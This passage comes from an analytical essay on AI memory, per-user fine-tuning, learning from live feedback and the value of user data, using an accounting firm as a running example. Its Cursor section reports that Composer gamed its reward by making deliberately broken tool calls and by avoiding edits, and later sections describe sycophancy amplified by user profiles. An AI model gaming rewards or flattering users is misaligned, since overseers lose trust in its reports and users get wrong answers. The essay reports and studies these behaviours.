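The improvement came from handling the same kind of chat history better, but ChatGPT still failed to follow preferences in more than a quarter of the cases. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail of past chats, and advises users to save anything it should always remember. In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user who had relied on saved memories as a set of exact settings calls the change to automatic summaries "really disruptive".

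Anthropic's Claude combines notes with search. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, paying users can have Claude search their old chats using retrieval, and each search appears in the conversation as a tool call. Claude also saves notes by topic during a chat, whereas an older version summarised everything once a day. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next chat starts with the new date. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the notes as short files that users can edit or delete and that Claude shares between chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks.

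Some of Anthropic's limits on Claude's memory would affect an accounting firm. Each project has its own memory, which helps keep one client's information separate from another's. Claude never saves financial account numbers, even on request. Memory is off by default for business customers, and organisations with certain data agreements can't use it. With both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete the notes made from it, so a firm that has to erase a client's data must also find and delete the notes.

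Google's Gemini can also draw on a user's past chats.

### What notes can't carry

If the weights don't change, only text carries over from one session to the next. Text is enough to convey a fact or a clear rule, such as which account to use for leased vans, but it is much less suited to conveying skill. After a year at the firm, a good bookkeeper may notice that an invoice looks wrong before being able to say why, and knowledge that the bookkeeper can't put into words can't be saved in a note. Even with a good note, the model has to receive it and apply it correctly every time, and models often failed at that on CL-bench.

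*Continual Learning Bench*, which is unrelated to CL-bench, tests whether systems improve with experience. The tasks in a series share some hidden structure, such as a codebase's layout or an opponent's strategy, which a system can discover only if it carries something over from earlier tasks. The systems tested range from plain in-context learning to purpose-built memory.

Plain in-context learning takes three of the top four places on the twelve-system leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning leads with an average reward of 0.196, at a cost of $30.43. The same model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes third with 0.185 and costs $38.60. The differences in reward are small, but there is little evidence here that more elaborate software helps a model learn from earlier work better than a plain record of that work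 does.

But a plain record takes up more of the context window with every task. The accounting firm would eventually have to cut it down to notes, and the model would still have to process those notes again for every invoice.

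## Training a model on a user's own data

An accounting firm can train a model on its past work to teach it habits that nobody has written down. The firm might collect 20,000 old invoices with the entries its bookkeepers made and fine-tune the model on those pairs, so that it becomes more likely to produce the right entry.

Training every weight takes a lot of memory, because the usual software keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. The firm would also have its own full-size copy of the model, which would take another 590 GB for Tencent's Hy3.

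### Low-rank adaptation

*LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It leaves each large weight matrix W as it is and learns a small correction beside it:

h = Wx + BAx

Here x is the list of numbers entering a layer and h is the list coming out. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, and the developer chooses a rank of 16. A then has 16 rows and reduces x to 16 numbers, which B expands into 8,192 corrections. Training adjusts only A and B, which together hold

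16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers

W holds about 67 million, or 256 times as many. In exchange, the correction can push the layer's output in only 16 independent directions.

That is often enough. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory for training by a factor of three. It matched or beat full fine-tuning on the four models in the 2021 experiments. Most of the memory saving comes from storing fewer running averages. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) puts the remaining memory use at three times the number of parameters in the adapter, the full set of A and B matrices.

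### A million adapters

An adapter with about 190 such pairs of matrices, at two bytes per number, takes up 100 MB. Storing one for each of a million users would take 100 TB, about as much as 170 copies of Hy3, and a large company can easily afford that.

To serve an adapter, the software can add BA to W in advance. The model then runs exactly as fast as before, but that copy works for only one user. To serve many people from one copy, the software has to compute Wx for everyone together and add each person's BAx. For the matrix above, computing BAx adds only about 0.4% to the arithmetic. The chips' memory also has to hold the adapters of everyone currently using the model, while the rest can stay on disk.

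A 100 MB adapter takes up as much memory as Hy3's cache for about 300 tokens of context. If the firm put 10,000 tokens of house rules in the context window instead, their cache would take up 3.3 GB.

A data centre can also handle the compute needed for training. An office worker writes about 600,000 tokens a year, by the earlier estimate. One pass over that text with a 70-billion-parameter model takes at most 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP, or about ten minutes on an H100 at 40% utilisation. A thousand H100s could do this for a million people in about a week. It is less certain that the model would learn anything useful from 600,000 tokens.

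### Whose model improves

"Training on user data" can describe three different practices:

- A service trains one adapter for each person, on that person's history alone.
- An organisation trains one model on its own records, and its staff share it.
- A developer trains one model on data from many users, and every customer gets it.

Only personal adapters and organisations' own models produce gains specific to a user. A model trained on pooled data may improve entirely because of users' data, but a new customer benefits as much as the people who supplied it. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between a person, who learns within one life, and a chatbot that its developer updates hourly with the latest news. Despite the updates, the chatbot is the same for everyone at any given moment.

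### How personal a personal adapter is

*PLUME* (2026) gives two objections to training a separate adapter for every user: the storage required, and overfitting when a user's data is scarce or uneven. Overfitting seems the more serious one, given the arithmetic above. An adapter with millions of parameters can memorise a few hundred examples without learning anything that helps with the next one.

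In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) asked how much of such an adapter is specific to its user. They looked for directions shared by 4.19-million-parameter adapters trained separately for different users. On four sets of tasks, 32 directions learned from one group of users captured 54% to 68% of other users' adapters, measured by the sum of the squared changes. Random directions captured less than 1%.

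Two users may need opposite corrections along the same direction, so this doesn't mean that more than half of every adapter is identical. But a service could learn the directions once from all its users, and store only how far to move along them for each person. The team built such a system. It uses the user's history and current request to select from a bank of shared corrections, then makes a final adjustment with eight numbers trained for each user. It beat private adapters on all six tasks.

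*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) takes an intermediate approach and trains about 32,000 numbers per user, which also roughly halves training time. At two bytes per number, the storage compares as follows.

| Trained for each user | Numbers per user | Storage for a million users |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 MB adapter | 50 million | 100 TB |
| Private adapter tested by Sui and colleagues | 4.19 million | 8.4 TB |
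| Method in *Beyond Retrieval* | 32,000 | 64 GB |
| Eight-number method of Sui and colleagues | 8 | 16 MB |

Eight two-byte numbers hold 128 bits, which may be enough to describe a user's taste but not to store a client list. A code this small suits the tests because their tasks are narrow, such as predicting what rating a person would give. The eight-number system still needs the user's history to select its corrections.

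Sui and colleagues found another weakness in private adapters. An ordinary adapter makes the same correction on every request, but on the two tasks they examined, differences between one user's requests accounted for 61% and 83% of the variation in which directions helped.

Limited memory makes it hard to fine-tune a model on a phone. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, note that high-end phones have 12 to 16 GB for everything they run, and that the weights of a typical phone model take up 3.2 GB even after compression. Fine-tuning needs far more memory than that. They instead use a second network, called a hypernetwork, which reads examples of the user's writing and outputs an adapter. Google trains the hypernetwork once, on data from many users, and the phone only has to run it. *Instant Personalized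 Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) had used the same idea without the limits of a phone, mostly with one task per user.

A hypernetwork depends on pooled data as well as personal data. It generates an adapter from the user's examples, but it learned how to do this from other people's data.

### One model for an organisation

Organisations have more data to train on. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on one year of the accounting firm's data, 60 million tokens, would take less than 18 hours of H100 time for a single pass. Preparing the examples would probably cost the firm more than the computation, because somebody has to remove old mistakes and entries made under rules that no longer apply.

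Adaption Labs, Hooker's company, offers tools for this, but outsiders can't easily check how well the resulting models work because the records and test cases belong to the customer. The customer could run its own test by training a model on invoices up to June and scoring it on those from July. It should compare the result with that of the unmodified model given the same earlier invoices in its context window, which is the cheaper alternative.

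### Learning from live use

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published two unusually detailed accounts of training on its customers' reactions. Its own staff wrote both accounts about the company's own products.

Cursor began with Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it has an expected reward of

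0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by showing a suggestion only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The real reward also depends on the size of the edit.

This kind of training works properly only on the current model's suggestions, so Cursor has to release each new version before collecting the next batch of reactions. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours, with Tab handling over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so accepted suggestions per request hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected, which is convenient for them but is a limited kind of learning.

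Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its model for larger coding jobs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) says that each round collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse. A round takes about five hours. In comparisons with live users, the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The reported gains in quality are small, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

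The model also learned to increase its reward without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded every example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail a task, because it then avoided the penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

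Independent tests don't show how much live use contributed. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $0.44 per task for the newer Composer 2.5 in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. But Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), so the result can't be credited to users' reactions.

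All these gains were in shared models. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would be much closer to what the forecast describes. They also describe the reward as noisy and say that progress requires large batches, so a single organisation would have difficulty supplying enough data. If a round takes one billion tokens, the accounting firm would need about 17 years to write that many, although Cursor's count includes text that the model reads and writes as well as what people type.

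### Learning from what users say next

Accepting or rejecting an edit conveys very little information. A written reply can convey more, and Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to train on it. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a whole sentence, and complains. The software shows the model the complaint along with the original question and recalculates the probability of each token in the sentence. It then scores each token by

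log(probability with the complaint / probability without it)

Tokens that look worse in light of the complaint get a negative score, and training makes them less likely. Nobody has to label anything, because the correction comes from the model's existing ability to interpret the complaint.

The team trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding questions. These gains also came from pooled data. The team also used the method to adapt to individual users, but only simulated ones, whose preferences are probably more consistent than those of real people.

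*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports improvements from training on real conversations, using each person's longer history as well as the latest reply. The training used a fixed collection of conversations, and the paper only proposes the continuous loop that Cursor runs.

### Updating weights while reading

Test-time training changes the weights while the model is in use. As the model goes through a long document, it also trains on it, so that later predictions benefit from what came before. After each batch of b tokens, the software updates the weights:

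new W = W − η × (average gradient of the loss over the b tokens)

where η sets the size of the step. In the design of Tandon and colleagues, b is 1,000 and the model can look back directly over only the last 8,000 tokens. A document of 128,000 tokens produces about 128 updates, and everything beyond the 8,000-token window has to survive in the weights. The updates change only some of the layers in the last quarter of the network. Each updated block also contains a second, frozen layer that protects what the model learned in pretraining.

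Updating an ordinary model this way helps only a little, because pretraining optimizes its weights to predict well without further updates. The team therefore trained its models to have low loss after the updates, which required calculating how a change in the starting weights would affect every later update.

The finished model, with 3 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens of context, predicted text slightly better than a model with full attention, which uses every earlier token. It also processed the input 2.7 times as fast. Part of its advantage in prediction did not come from learning from the document, because it was already present in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. Towards the end of the document, the two models predicted almost equally well. The updates still helped considerably, since the short window did much worse without them.

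The test-time-trained model recalled exact details poorly. When the researchers hid a pass key in 128,000 tokens of text, the full-attention model found it 99% of the time and the test-time-trained model 6% of the time. A model that processed the accounting firm's ledger this way might learn how the firm usually treats repairs but forget that van repairs go under account 7320, so it would also need the ledger in a searchable store.

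Training also took 3.4 times as long as usual at 8,000 tokens, the length used for most pretraining. The team expects to speed this up, possibly by starting from a pretrained model. The experiments used books, so they don't show what would happen over months of one person's work.

### Models that write their own training data

Training a model on a document as it stands can teach it little. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* by training a 7-billion-parameter model on short passages and then asking it questions about them without showing it the passages again. Their system, SEAL, has the model write a "self-edit", a set of statements that follow from a passage, and then trains a low-rank adapter on it. Reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that lead to the most correct answers, so the model gets better at writing them.

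| Training data | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone added less than a point, so a model trained on a firm's raw handbook may still be unable to answer questions about it. Rewriting the material helped a great deal, but even SEAL got more than half the questions wrong. The researchers chose passages that the model could easily understand in its context window, so for looking up facts, supplying the text would work much better than training on it.

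Trying out one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system has to train and test a model each time. Two rounds with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage take about four to six hours if the self-edits are tried one after another. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) has a newer model search for ways of writing self-edits, whereas SEAL used a fixed template. Like SEAL, it limits self-edits to training data and training settings, although self-edits could in principle also change the software around the model.

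### Forgetting and outdated facts

Zweiger and colleagues also gave SEAL a series of passages, updated the model after each one, and tested it again on all the earlier passages. Its accuracy on them gradually declined but didn't collapse. This decline is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because each update changes parameters that the model's earlier learning also depends on. The researchers had done nothing to prevent it. A working assistant would need far more updates than they tested.

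Low-rank adaptation limits the damage because it leaves the original W intact, so removing the adapter restores the original model. But new training can still overwrite what the adapter learned earlier. A developer can mix old examples into each new round of training, but then has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

Information is harder to remove from an adapter than from a file of notes. If the accounting firm moves van repairs from account 7320 to account 7350, somebody can update the notes by changing one line. In an adapter, no single weight holds the old rule, and hundreds of past invoices have reinforced it. The firm has to correct those examples and train again. Until then, it can only put the new rule in the context window and hope that it outweighs the training. If a client wants its records deleted, the firm would likewise have to retrain the adapter without them.

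### Noisy feedback from a few people

People accept wrong entries when in a hurry and reject correct ones because of the wording. A large service can average out such errors. Distinguishing a 26% acceptance rate from a 25% one takes about 30,000 suggestions from each version of a model (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). Tab handles that many requests in seven seconds. A bookkeeper who processes 50 invoices a day would need 600 working days for each version, and a firm with 100 such bookkeepers would need six days.

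Continuous learning from reactions is therefore much more practical for an organisation than for one person. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If everyone at a firm habitually accepts the wrong tax code, training will make the model use it more consistently.

### When a new base model arrives

An adapter is a correction to one particular W. A new model has different weights and often matrices of different sizes, so the old A and B are useless to it. The firm can keep its examples, but it has to train and test everything again.

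Cursor has faced this on a large scale. Composer 2 and 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Indian Express, a Cursor executive said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. In May 2026 the company announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute. Cursor has since become part of SpaceX (Cursor, 2026). What Composer learned from users' reactions won't carry over to a new model unless Cursor trains on the stored data again or uses the old model as a teacher.

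The faster general models improve, the sooner an adapted one falls behind. Suppose training a model on a firm's data improves its work for that firm as much as a gain of five ECI points would. If general models improve by 15 points a year, they catch up in four months. At 3.8 points a year, the slowest pace in the earlier example, they take about 16 months. This comparison covers only skill, since new general models still wouldn't know the firm's clients. But a slowdown in general progress would make training on a user's data a better investment, even if the data became no more useful.

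## How much user data improves results

The last example assumed that training on a firm's data is worth five ECI points, but researchers haven't measured its value on that scale. They have studied two effects. User data can produce an answer that a person likes better, such as a letter in the style of the partner who will sign it. It can also make a task possible, such as booking a repair under an account number that appears only in the firm's ledger. Many benchmarks test how well models match a person's tastes. The evidence on inside knowledge, like that account number, comes mostly from studies of people at work and from AI companies' own records.

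### Matching a person's tastes

The standard test of personalisation is LaMP (2023), in which a model receives part of a real person's history and must predict something else that person did. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) counts three classification tasks and four writing tasks in LaMP. For example, a model may have to predict how many stars a shopper gave a product, or write the headline a particular journalist would have written. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) explains the two ways to divide the data: train on a person's early history and test on their later behaviour, or train on some people and test on others.

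For a rating, the score is the average number of stars by which the model misses. For written answers, a common score is

ROUGE-1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's words that appear in the person's text, and R is the share of the person's words that appear in the model's. If a journalist wrote "Council approves new bridge" and the model writes "City council backs new bridge", three words match, so P is 0.6, R is 0.75 and the score is 0.67. The journalist might have been just as happy with the model's version. LaMP therefore measures how well a system imitates someone, which is only a rough guide to what that person would prefer.

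*Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Privacy-Preserving Personalization of Large Language Models* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) compares two ways of using a user's history. Retrieving past examples improved LaMP scores by 14.92% on average over the same model without user data. Training a separate adapter for each user improved them by 1.07%, and doing both improved them by 15.98%. Adapters helped more when users had longer histories.

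That may explain why *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) reported better results for adapters. It tested the 100 users with the longest histories, and personal adapters outperformed methods that only put user data in the prompt.

Stronger reasoning has not clearly made models better at personalization. *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) tested a general model and a reasoning model on 200 LaMP users, with no personal examples, one random example, and one or four retrieved examples. The reasoning model did not consistently do better, and any advantage it had shrank with retrieved examples. On the citation task, the general model answered in three or four tokens, while the reasoning model wrote hundreds.

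Research on LaMP continues, but mostly with small open models. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses Qwen3.5-9B to test how little of a person's history a system needs, and its search returns at most 20 records. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) tests another way of building user profiles on the same six public tasks. Such studies help a company choose a method, but they can't show whether personal data becomes more or less valuable as general models improve.

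### Remembering people as they change

While LaMP histories consist of finished items, such as reviews and headlines, PersonaMem tests what a chatbot learns about someone over many conversations. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 20 invented people, over 180 conversation histories and about 6,000 questions of seven kinds. The people's tastes change in response to events in their lives. The model has to recall what they said, follow the changes, and choose the reply that suits them now. GPT-4.5, o1 and other leading models of the time answered about half the questions correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing among the four options.

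Real users rarely list their preferences. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested whether models could infer preferences from conversations in which users mostly reveal them indirectly, while asking for help with something else. Leading models scored between 37% and 48%. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, scored 53% after reinforcement learning on this task, ahead of GPT-5. A version that kept a 2,000-token memory instead of the 32,000-token conversation history scored 55%.

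The trained model did better without any extra information about the test users. A developer could give every customer the same skill, so improvements on personalisation benchmarks don't necessarily come from more user data.

Newer benchmarks use longer or more realistic histories. *DynamicMem* (2026) provides an average of over two million tokens per simulated user and tests memory systems at five quarterly checkpoints. If someone has changed their workout routine, the system gets credit only for the current one, and it must also use that information to help the person. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) starts from the real social-media activity of 200 people, averaging more than 4,000 events each over 30 days, and builds simulated conversations and app records around it. *SocialPersona* (2026) combines real users' posts and images and infers preferences from what they did.

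These tests are closer to a personal assistant's job, but they still mostly measure whether a system understands the user. A model could learn that an accountant prefers short, formal answers and still book an invoice to the wrong account.

### Outsiders and maintainers

The clearest measurement of how much inside knowledge helps comes from a comparison of people. While developing its time horizon metric, METR gave contractors some issues from its own software repository. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

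METR's contractors were skilled programmers, but they had to learn how the code worked and where to make changes. METR's time horizons are based on how long such outsiders take. If the same ratio applied, a maintainer would need only 7 to 24 minutes for a task that METR counts as two hours.

The ratio also gives a rough upper limit on how much context could help a model. If full access to a project lengthened a model's horizon as much as it shortened people's working time, the horizon would grow 5- to 18-fold. If horizons double every four months, general progress would produce the same increase in 9 to 17 months. But METR compared only a small number of issues. The maintainers also had months of practice, software already working on their computers and habits they might not be able to explain, and a firm can't give a model all of that in documents.

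Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 examined requests that businesses' software sent to Claude. Across types of task, 1% more input text was associated with about 0.38% more output. If that relationship held over a wide range, doubling the input would be associated with 30% more output, and ten times the input with 2.4 times as much. Anthropic suggested that the need to gather scattered company information could hold back the use of AI for complex work.

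This is weak evidence that context improves results. A request to summarise a contract naturally has a longer input and output than a request to classify an email. To measure the benefit, a researcher would have to vary the context on the same task and score the answer instead of counting its words.

The Index's January 2026 edition compared success on tasks of different lengths, with Claude judging both length and success. Claude's success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about 3.5 hours when companies' software used it, but on tasks of about 19 hours in its chat app. People in a chat can supply missing facts, correct mistakes or divide the job into smaller parts. They may also avoid giving the chatbot long jobs they expect it to fail, so the difference doesn't measure the value of their help.

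### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies' own research better shows how models handle real work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it had risen from 13% to 35%. According to the company's September report, an AI classifier judges the outcomes, and uncertain ones are left out.

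In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the blogger Ramez Naam compares such figures with benchmark trends. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give about nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times longer. By this comparison, the original *AI 2027* forecast is more than 100 times too long.

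Google's safety report on its October model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes the same research in more general terms. Google found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it.

The 80% threshold makes a large difference to Naam's conclusion. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check, using the same kind of curve as METR's:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

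Here p is the success rate, t is the length of the task, and a and b are fitted constants. Placing OpenAI's two groups of tasks at their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these horizons:

| Month in 2026 | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's four-month trend. At 80%, it grew by only about 30% in seven months. The October value happens to match Naam's, although he raised his estimate to allow for unclear requests and tool errors. Two points are very few for a curve, and the 80% values are far below two hours, where the data used here begin. Still, the calculation shows how OpenAI's data could suggest either rapid progress or very little, depending on the success rate used.

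The 80% horizon is sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. In an invented example, an agent has a horizon of 16 hours at 50% success and four hours at 80%. If 15% of requests now fail regardless of length, perhaps because the agent can't open a file, the 50% horizon drops to about 11 hours and the 80% horizon to one hour. If 20% fail this way, the agent can't exceed 80% success on even the shortest tasks. A few missing facts or broken tools could therefore give an agent a very short 80% horizon even if it can also finish long jobs.

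An agent that can handle only short tasks can still be useful. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers in an internal poll preferred the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer's help plus a 2024 model. The researchers can check the agent's work and try again.

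### Whose hours count

Part of the gap between benchmarks and company data may come from whose time is measured. METR measures task length by how long an outsider would take. OpenAI uses the estimated time a human would take, which could mean someone who already knows its systems. If so, the October horizon of 2.2 hours at 50% success corresponds to 11 to 40 hours for an outsider, since METR's ratio implies that outsiders take 5 to 18 times as long. That range includes both METR's minimum of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and Todd's extrapolation, so this difference could explain most of the gap at 50%.

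A gap remains at 80%, where sixteen minutes for an insider would be about 1.3 to 5 hours for an outsider, still well short of the nine hours that benchmarks suggest. Naam acknowledges that insider and outsider times differ, by up to tenfold in his estimate, but argues that this is too little to explain gaps of 33 and 41 times.

The conversion shows only that the two time scales differ, not that agents would catch up with insiders if they had more information. To judge how much missing context matters, we need to know why agents fail.

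### Other reasons agents fail

OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work doesn't fit well with the idea that missing context is the main problem. If it were, agents should do badly wherever the work depends on a company's private systems. The figures for technical questions and for building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report by the Russian site iXBT.

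| Kind of work | Success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

All of this work involves systems that outsiders don't know, yet agents answer most technical questions successfully. In September, OpenAI reported that its agents were very good at troubleshooting internal infrastructure. Fewer researchers were going to other teams' office hours for help, and one team had stopped holding them. Agents seem able to find much of the local knowledge that people have recorded in code, logs or documents.

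Something else must therefore explain the low scores, at least in part. Writing code to serve models may be harder, and monitoring a run may take less time than building an environment. OpenAI's public breakdown doesn't hold task length constant, so the comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of length.

Vague requests are another possible explanation. A researcher may ask an agent to "clean up the results" without deciding what a clean result would be. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks and for errors in the agents' tools, and still got only 16 minutes. This suggests that vague requests and tool errors aren't the whole explanation, though the adjustment depends on how accurately such cases can be identified from a record. A request can also be clear and still depend on a fact that the agent has no way to find, such as something said in the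 corridor.

Benchmarks could also make models look better than they are at everyday work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks could be scored automatically, involved no other agents, and rarely required careful use of limited resources or carried severe penalties for mistakes. Lee (2026) adds in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the goal of real work may change as the work proceeds, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. These differences would leave a gap between benchmark results and everyday performance even if the agent had every relevant document.

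The most direct evidence is for weak judgement. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle to plan experiments and judge research, and that work they present as finished can contain errors. Missing context may explain some of this, since judging experiments well requires knowing which ones the team has already tried. But in METR's November tests, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, where most of the information they needed was in the text.

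OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September report. A researcher might intervene to give an agent missing information, such as which dataset the team has abandoned, or to correct poor judgement, such as comparing two models on different test questions. Sorting a few hundred interventions into these two groups would give a first estimate of how much context matters. OpenAI published counts of the interventions without sorting them.

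Changes in the task mix also make the trend harder to interpret. Researchers may give better agents harder jobs, which would lower the success rate, or learn which jobs agents do well and delegate more of those, which would raise it. OpenAI warns that changes in what people delegate may account for part of the rise.

Missing context does limit AI models, and METR's contractors show that the limit can be large. But the differences between kinds of work and the failures of judgement suggest that many long tasks would remain unfinished even if models had company data.

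### When a profile makes answers worse

Personal data can also make answers worse, most obviously by increasing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested models with and without those conversations. A memory profile of the user had the largest effect, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of excessive agreement by 45%.

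Some of the effect did not depend on knowing the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when its context was synthetic conversations unrelated to the user. But models reflected a user's political or personal viewpoint more only when they could correctly infer it from the conversations, so better memory could make this kind of sycophancy worse.

*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that personalised models sometimes answer factual questions in line with a user's history instead of the truth. If an accountant has repeatedly claimed a tax deduction that the rules don't allow, an assistant that remembers those claims may treat it as valid. The answer would match the accountant's expectations, so the accountant would be less likely to check it.

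Training on people's approval creates a similar problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it was too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. ChatGPT's memory of users also made the problem worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

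These harms are easy to miss in personalisation scores. On LaMP, a system that predicts a person's mistaken rating or clumsy headline gets full marks, because the benchmark treats whatever the person did as correct. A study of accuracy has to count the errors that user data adds as well as those it removes. Suppose a firm's notes correct 60 entries in 1,000 but introduce errors into 15 that the model would otherwise have got right. The net gain is 4.5 percentage points instead of 6, and the 15 new errors may be harder to find than the 60 that were corrected.

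### The missing comparison

The published evidence lacks a controlled comparison of the same model with and without a user's data, repeated across several generations of models. For each generation g, the gain would be

gain(g) = success with the user's data − success without it

The forecast's third claim is about what will drive progress from year to year, so one large gain from user data at a single moment is not enough to support it. If the gain shrinks from one model generation to the next, general models need the data less, perhaps because they guess the usual accounting treatment correctly. If it grows, newer models are making better use of the same files.

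A good experiment would also test the model with another user's data of the same length. Long contexts can reduce accuracy, and Jain and colleagues found that even irrelevant conversations can change a model's behaviour. Without this comparison, researchers could mistake an effect of extra text for an effect of personal information.

CL-bench comes closest to measuring how much user data helps on tasks that need new information. The gain from the supplied documents was smaller for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1. But the benchmark's tasks were chosen to be almost impossible without the documents, so the results are little help in estimating how much of a typical firm's work is like that.

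The full experiment would need many tasks because it measures a change in a difference. Detecting a five-point change in the gain between two generations would take about 3,000 tasks in each of the four conditions, if success rates are around 50% and the results are independent. Using the same tasks in every condition would reduce the number. That is a big project for a university, but a company whose agents already handle thousands of tasks a day could withhold saved notes from a small random share of those tasks and have graders who don't know which tasks those were score the results.

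## Whether further gains depend on user data

The forecast's third claim is true only if user data supplies most of the improvement from one year to the next, or if that improvement would be impossible without it. User data can help with every task and still contribute little to that improvement.

### What public text can't contain

General models lack some facts because nobody has published them. Suppose one of the accounting firm's clients signed a lease for its vans last month, and a partner knows that this client disputes any invoice without a purchase order. The lease is private and recent, and the partner has never written down this habit. A better general model can guess what clients usually do, but it can't work out that this client is an exception.

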